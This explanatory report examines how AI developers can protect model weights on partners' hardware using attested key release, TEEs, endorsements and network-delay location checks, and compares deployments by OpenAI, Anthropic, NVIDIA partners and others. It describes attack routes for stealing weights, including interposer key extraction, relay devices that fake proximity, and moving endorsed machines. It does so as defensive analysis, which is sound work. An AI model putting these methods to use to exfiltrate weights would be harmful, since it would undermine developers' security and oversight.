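*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre and continue to produce acceptable reports elsewhere. The reports would remain acceptable until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. Intel's software gives endorsements a default lifetime of five years, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement. A factory reset gives the machine a new PIID, which makes the old endorsement useless, but whoever moved the machine would have no reason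 to perform one.

A developer can instead require endorsements that expire after 30 days. A machine that left the building would then fail verification within a month, provided the partner stopped endorsing it. If the partner removed the machine, the partner could sign another endorsement, but the developer would then have a signed false statement to use in court if the removal were discovered.

POE is less demanding than DCEA because it does not examine the host's software. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think POE may be enough in an ordinary cloud, where one company owns the hardware and runs the host. The tools are still new. In the forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, the Intel moderator Benny_Intel announced a first release of the endorsement generator, which could extract chip identities, the step before creating signed endorsements. The earlier essay found no equivalent for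 AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Measuring network delay

All the methods so far depend on somebody's records, whereas methods based on network delay depend on the speed of light. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) mentions a rough location estimate as an alternative to relying only on cryptography.

A measuring station at a known place sends a random challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go both ways:

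maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 2 ms, the responder is within about 200 km of the station. A cautious developer would use 300 km, because radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fibre. A circle with a radius of 200 km covers about 126,000 square kilometres, so the result can help identify a country but cannot distinguish a data centre from a neighbouring building. Measurements from several stations can narrow the area.

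The time a server needs to sign its reply makes the result less precise. If signing takes 10 ms, a server 200 km away replies after about 12 ms. A developer that does not know the signing time has to treat all 12 ms as travel time, and can conclude only that the server is within 1,200 km. Busy networks add further delay, and Rezabek and colleagues criticise delay-based methods for this inaccuracy. Because added delay can only make a server look farther away than it is, the station can repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

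The harder problem is that the machine that replies may not be the one running the model. Suppose a partner puts a small computer 100 km from the station and runs the model on a GPU server 3,000 km from that computer. If the station accepts any correct reply, the small computer can answer in about 1 ms, which makes the GPU server appear to be nearby.

The developer can require a signature from a key that exists only inside the confidential VM. The small computer then has to forward the challenge to the GPU server, and the wait of at least 30 ms for an answer exposes the relay. But network delay limits only the distance to the nearest device that can produce the right answer. If the partner has extracted the VM's signing key with an interposer, the small computer can sign the reply itself. The partner could also leave an uncompromised VM running near the station and use a stolen copy of the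 weights somewhere else.

Satellite positioning has a similar weakness, since it locates the receiver and not the server. It also requires extra hardware.

### How much the TEE.fail researchers' advice helps

Chuang and colleagues discuss two defences against their own attack. One is to check that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. The other, which is stricter, is to give secrets only to listed CPUs in places known to be secure. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network, for example, lets machines on Azure join without manual approval, while other machines must be on an allow-list or be approved by a vote.

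An allow-list of processors works very well against outsiders. A thief who has copied the encrypted weights could buy a second-hand Intel server and use TEE.fail to forge a report. The key-release service would still refuse him, because the forged report carries the identity of the processor he bought, which is not on the list. He would have to get into the partner's building and attack a listed server. Since an allow-list takes little effort, a developer should use one even if it fully trusts its partner.

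The advice is much less effective against the partner. Its technicians could carry out the attack on a listed server and put the server back. Because the theft would take place at the right address, all the location information would still be correct. The chip would be on the allow-list and in the provider's registry, its endorsement would be valid, and its replies would arrive on time.

Knowing the address is still useful if the building is well guarded. The essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. It argues that an interposer attack there would involve a chain of people, any of whom might leave traces or report it. This is a good reason to expect an attack by a few dishonest employees to fail, but not one ordered by management or a government. The argument also does not apply to a small provider with only one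 guard.

To depend less on the partner, the developer needs someone else to watch the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the large clouds by combining attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. They compare this to Apple's hardware checks, although Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that outsiders cannot verify those checks.

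A developer could seal each server during the visit when it compiles the allow-list. If a later inspection finds a broken seal, the developer would remove the server's chips from the list and examine every key release to them since the previous inspection. An attack that takes 15 minutes would be over long before the inspection, but the developer would know which copies of the weights to investigate.

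## Who uses attested key release for model weights, and at what cost

Most public statements about attested key release describe research or products for sale. NVIDIA names two developers, SpaceXAI and Deepgram, whose weights its confidential computing protects on customers' premises, but it does not say in its short summaries who holds the keys or the release records. Large developers more often withhold the weights from customers. In its reference architecture, NVIDIA writes that frontier labs protect their models by serving them through cloud APIs. Customers then never receive the weights, but a cloud provider that runs the model does.

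### OpenAI's 2024 proposal

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six security measures, beginning with trusted computing for GPUs and other AI accelerators. The company wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine, and weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded on the GPU. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could build a device allow-list into the encryption by encrypting weights for particular GPUs.

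Current NVIDIA hardware does part of what OpenAI proposed, but the confidential VM normally decrypts the weights in CPU memory. This is one step earlier than in the proposal, and it happens on the processors that researchers have attacked most successfully. OpenAI had called the technology nascent, pointed to past CPU vulnerabilities and warned that GPU versions would have flaws too.

OpenAI's later statements show continued interest but do not confirm that it uses attested key release. It has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". For deployments on infrastructure in partner countries, it promises that nobody will gain access without its direct approval, and says it enforces this with monitoring and auditing. A company could keep that promise with or without attestation.

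OpenAI is also developing an inference chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom and plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026. If the chip can sign attestation reports, OpenAI could certify each chip itself instead of relying on NVIDIA. A partner could still attack the CPU in the same server.

### Anthropic's loader

The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic presents a reference design, not a running system. It describes two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected area. If the accelerator has its own TEE, the weights can be sent to it encrypted. If not, the CPU's TEE can treat the accelerator as an attached device that no other software may use. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and the paper warns that this arrangement "is not airtight".

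Anthropic was building something close to the arrangement without an accelerator TEE, because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) outlines the system:

1. A small program called the loader starts in its own virtual machine, which the hypervisor isolates from the rest of the server.
2. A TPM, a security chip, measures each stage of the start-up. A key server checks the result and releases the key only if the machine is running the approved loader.
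3. The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. It returns only encrypted results.
4. The rest of the inference software runs outside the protected area and sends requests to the loader as if it were an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

The advantage of this design over measuring the whole inference server is that Anthropic can change most of the inference software, which it does often, without approving a new measurement. But the release record would identify the loader and not the signed programs it accepted later. Anthropic would need a separate record of what the build server had signed to know which code had handled the weights.

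The design gives much less protection against the cloud provider than against an intruder who has broken into the surrounding inference software. Anthropic wrote that, until the hardware improved, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. A provider that altered its own hypervisor could probably read the loader's memory, and the release record would look normal. Anthropic was also exploring having other parties check the code and run independent key servers.

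Anthropic described all this as early work and said it was too soon to predict what it would become. The post is weak evidence about what Anthropic runs today, because it is more than a year old and the company may have since finished, changed or dropped the system.

### Products and named deployments

Dell's arrangement with SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, most closely matches the problem of protecting a valuable model on someone else's machines. According to NVIDIA, the two companies use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights and customers' data on premises. How much SpaceXAI can learn about its weights depends on whether it or the customer runs the key-release service.

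Deepgram, which makes voice models, works with Fortanix to keep its weights encrypted on the premises of regulated businesses. Fortanix (2025) advertises a platform for such sites in which a hardware security module controls key release after a combined attestation. The advertisement is evidence that the method is on sale, but it does not establish who administers the module at a given site.

Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud. NVIDIA says that confidential computing on Blackwell protects customers' prompts and fine-tuning data there, and lets model owners guard against unauthorised access. Google owns the models, so it has a reason to control the key to the weights, but NVIDIA's statement does not establish that Google controls it.

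Cohere promises in its *Security Model* that neither it nor the cloud provider can read the prompts and responses of customers who use Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere makes no comparable promise about who can decrypt the weights, although the hardware that protects the prompts probably makes the weights harder to steal too.

When OPAQUE released its Weight Custody Manifest, the company's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that "today's Confidential AI protects the customer from the model", whereas he said OPAQUE's standard protects the model from the customer. He was promoting his own product, but his description of existing systems fits several of the best-known ones. NVIDIA presents Apple's use of NVIDIA GPUs in Private Cloud Compute as a way to keep users' conversations private. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp has the same purpose.

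Corvex (2026) has offered protection for model weights in early availability since March 2026. It claims that the weights are decrypted only in GPU memory and never appear in the server's main memory. If so, its design would be closer to OpenAI's proposal than NVIDIA's usual method is, and would remove one of the easier places to steal the weights. The claim comes from Corvex's own announcement, so a developer should ask to see how the GPU obtains the key without the CPU software being able to read it.

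| System | Stage | What it is meant to protect | Who holds the key to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 measures | Proposal | Weights and prompts | Not settled |
| Anthropic's loader | Research in June 2025 | Weights and prompts | A key server, possibly several independent ones |
| SpaceXAI models on Dell servers | In use, according to NVIDIA | Weights and customer data | Not stated by NVIDIA |
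| Deepgram with Fortanix | In use, according to NVIDIA | Weights and audio | Not stated by NVIDIA |
| Gemini on premises | Product | Prompts, fine-tuning data and the model | Unclear |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Product | Prompts and responses | Cohere makes no promise |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Early availability | Weights | The owner of the weights, according to Corvex |

More products are coming for developers that rent whole physical machines. NVIDIA advertises "Confidential Bare-Metal", in which an AI lab operates and verifies dedicated servers itself without having to trust the infrastructure provider. CoreWeave also plans to offer confidential computing, starting with bare-metal machines, which the largest developers usually rent.

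### The dispute about Anthropic's weights in the cloud

Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its June 2025 post does not establish that Anthropic holds the keys or the release records for weights on those companies' clouds.

Habryka questioned Anthropic's security commitments in a forum debate. He described a simple attack in which a senior Amazon executive decides to get a copy of Claude's weights, goes to an inference server and manipulates the hardware, for example by reading the memory connections. He thought ordinary cloud data centres could not withstand this, and offered to bet at two to one that an independent expert would agree with him about Anthropic's exposure.

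A commenter replied that Habryka had not shown why the existing safeguards were inadequate. His understanding was that the model ran inside a locked-down TEE, that a hardware security module supplied keys as needed, and that the buildings were designed to limit what insiders could do. He also said that the same providers run computing services for top-secret US government work. Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in normal Amazon data centres too.

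Neither Habryka nor the commenter documented Anthropic's arrangements. The commenter said his account of the TEE and the key module was his own understanding, and Habryka relied partly on conversations with Anthropic employees who were not up to date on the subject. The best documented fact is Anthropic's statement that it would rely on providers for physical and hypervisor security. This supports Habryka's view that a provider's leadership could defeat the technical protection. It doesn't settle the commenter's main point, that guards, audits and contracts make such a theft unlikely.

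TEE.fail also supports part of Habryka's argument, though the researchers did not test Anthropic's servers.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that uses such a mix cannot rely on NVIDIA's attestation for all of its machines. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) surveys which accelerators support confidential computing and reports that TPUs do not yet. The essay also argues that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre. This is right for theft, since a thief needs only one copy. It also matters for the developer's records, because a complete log for the NVIDIA machines does not cover a copy on a TPU.

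A provider can still build a protected service around an accelerator that lacks this support. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, notes that Google runs Private AI Compute, its private service for AI requests, on TPUs. Anthropic's loader takes a similar approach in principle, in which attested software controls access to an accelerator that cannot attest for itself. The developer then has a signed report about the loader but none from the accelerator.

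The Nitro System provides much of the protection on Amazon's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list it alongside Intel's and AMD's technologies for isolating confidential workloads. A key release can depend on a Nitro attestation, but AWS designs the system that signs the attestation. For Trainium, the developer should ask whether the attestation covers the accelerator's firmware and identity, or only the virtual machine that controls the accelerator.

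Adding attestation to TPUs or Trainium would help less than it does on NVIDIA's GPUs, because one company (Google for TPUs, Amazon for Trainium) would make the chip, certify its signing key and operate the server. A dishonest partner in that position could sign a false report without extracting a key, whereas a partner with NVIDIA GPUs has to get around a certificate that NVIDIA controls. Attestation would still help against individual employees and intruders. For evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the company itself, the developer would need another organisation to certify the chips or inspect the machines.

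The forum post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. If they do, they may end up paying for much of the hardware and software that weight protection needs in the course of meeting users' demand for privacy. A developer would still have to add the key policy and the log.

### What RAND asks for

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The two highest, SL4 and SL5, are meant to resist thieves ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says it strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels "when available".

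According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE must include protection against physical attacks, and the key that encrypts the weights must be generated confidentially and stored inside the TEE. Developers must also specify the code in advance, have it audited, and sign it, and the audit must confirm that the code does not leak the weights.

RAND's condition on physical attacks is the hardest to meet, because AMD and Intel do not design against such attacks. So a developer that turns on confidential mode on a standard server does not meet RAND's conditions, even if every attestation passes.

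Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key-release service: the cloud provider's own key system, a machine that the developer controls, and the TEE itself. They read RAND's condition on the key as effectively requiring the TEE. A key that never leaves the TEE cannot leak from an outside service or an administrator's account. However, some TEEs have no permanent private storage, so the service may have to keep the key in encrypted memory and run without interruption. If it stops, the key is lost unless another protected machine has a copy.

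This also removes the developer's simplest source of evidence. An outside service receives each request for a key, while a service inside the TEE may decrypt the weights repeatedly without contacting anyone. The developer can require the measured software to send an entry to an outside log before each decryption, but then depends on that software for the record. RAND's condition is good for preventing theft, but a developer that wants independent records has to add them.

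For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that even the developer might not have direct access to the weights. It could train the model inside a TEE, or encrypt the finished weights and destroy the unencrypted copy. The log would then be more informative, because no unencrypted copy would remain after training, as one normally does. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team to look for unknown vulnerabilities in the components that protect the weights. This team would be a large permanent expense for a small developer.

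### The effect on speed

In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA claims that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal performance, based on its own tests with Blackwell GPUs. That figure is the best result, not an average, and NVIDIA says that actual results depend on the workload, platform and configuration.

For inference, the main source of delay is often the extra time needed to send each piece of work securely to the GPU. If this adds 5 microseconds, a task that takes 100 microseconds becomes 5% slower, but one that takes a millisecond becomes only 0.5% slower. Grouping many users' requests into larger batches therefore reduces the percentage slowdown. A service that answers one user at a time, as quickly as possible, will usually slow down more.

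Encrypting the connection between CPU and GPU also slows the system. The slowdown is small while a model answers ordinary requests, because the weights are already on the GPU, but larger at start-up, when they have to be loaded. If encryption reduced the transfer rate from 50 to 10 gigabytes per second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take 100 seconds to load instead of 20. The attestation check typically runs once, at start-up, and doesn't slow later requests.

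Independent results on older hardware are a little less favourable. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside Intel's TDX and SGX, which reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. In their tests on H100 GPUs, confidential mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

| Throughput in confidential mode | GPUs needed to do the work of 1,000 ordinary GPUs |
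|---|---|
| 98% (NVIDIA's best case on Blackwell) | About 1,020 |
| 96% (smallest loss in the H100 range) | About 1,042 |
| 92% (largest loss in the H100 range) | About 1,087 |

At this scale, the difference between NVIDIA's best case and the worst H100 result is 67 GPUs. That is a noticeable expense but probably not a reason for a large developer to leave valuable weights unprotected.

Reaching the best speeds under confidential computing can require changes to software, although many programs will run with "no code changes", as NVIDIA advertises. Engineers had to change FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, because it could not reliably choose the fastest routine in confidential mode using its usual timers. They also changed SGLang, a program for serving language models, so that copying results back to the CPU no longer held up other work. A developer with its own inference software may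 have to make similar changes.

### The effect on operations

For many developers, the larger burden will be keeping thousands of machines approved. In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC, reported by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents cited difficulties with validating attestation and 75% cited a lack of skills. In the same survey, 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and 57% were running pilots. These figures cover every use of the technology, so they do not show how many organisations use it to protect model weights.

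A developer that releases inference software three times a week for four hardware configurations has to approve about 600 sets of software image measurements a year. Each approval requires a build that others can reproduce, or a comparison of the finished program with its source code. The build tools need checking too. A 2016 conference talk cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic showed that one set of enclave tools downloaded components over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. Anthropic's small loader would greatly reduce the number of approvals, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed loader could serve many models with few changes.

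A machine that fails attestation cannot serve the model, even if the cause is harmless. If an unapproved firmware update reaches 5 of 500 servers with eight GPUs each, 40 GPUs stand idle until someone approves or reverses it. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $2,880 a day. Testing each update on a few servers before installing it everywhere is a better remedy than loosening the policy, which becomes tempting when such failures are frequent.

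A TEE also disables debuggers, memory dumps and performance counters, which engineers usually use. When a model gives strange answers or slows down on one server, they may have to reproduce the fault on an unprotected test machine with a less valuable model.

Developers need to plan for outages of the key-release service from the start. Suppose each VM must renew its permission every 24 hours, and renewals are spread evenly over the day. If VMs wait until the last moment to renew, a six-hour outage stops a quarter of the fleet. If they start trying after 12 hours, the same outage stops none of the VMs already running, but the log gets roughly twice as many entries. VMs that restart during the outage still cannot get a key, so the developer needs spare capacity or a backup service. The backup must write to the same log, or an attacker could use it to get a key without the release appearing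 there.

Keeping the key service offline between uses, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for especially risky models, also adds work, because a person or an automated system has to reconnect it whenever a server restarts. This work may be acceptable for a model on twenty servers with a few trusted users, but in a public service with thousands of servers, restarts are so frequent that the key service would rarely be offline.
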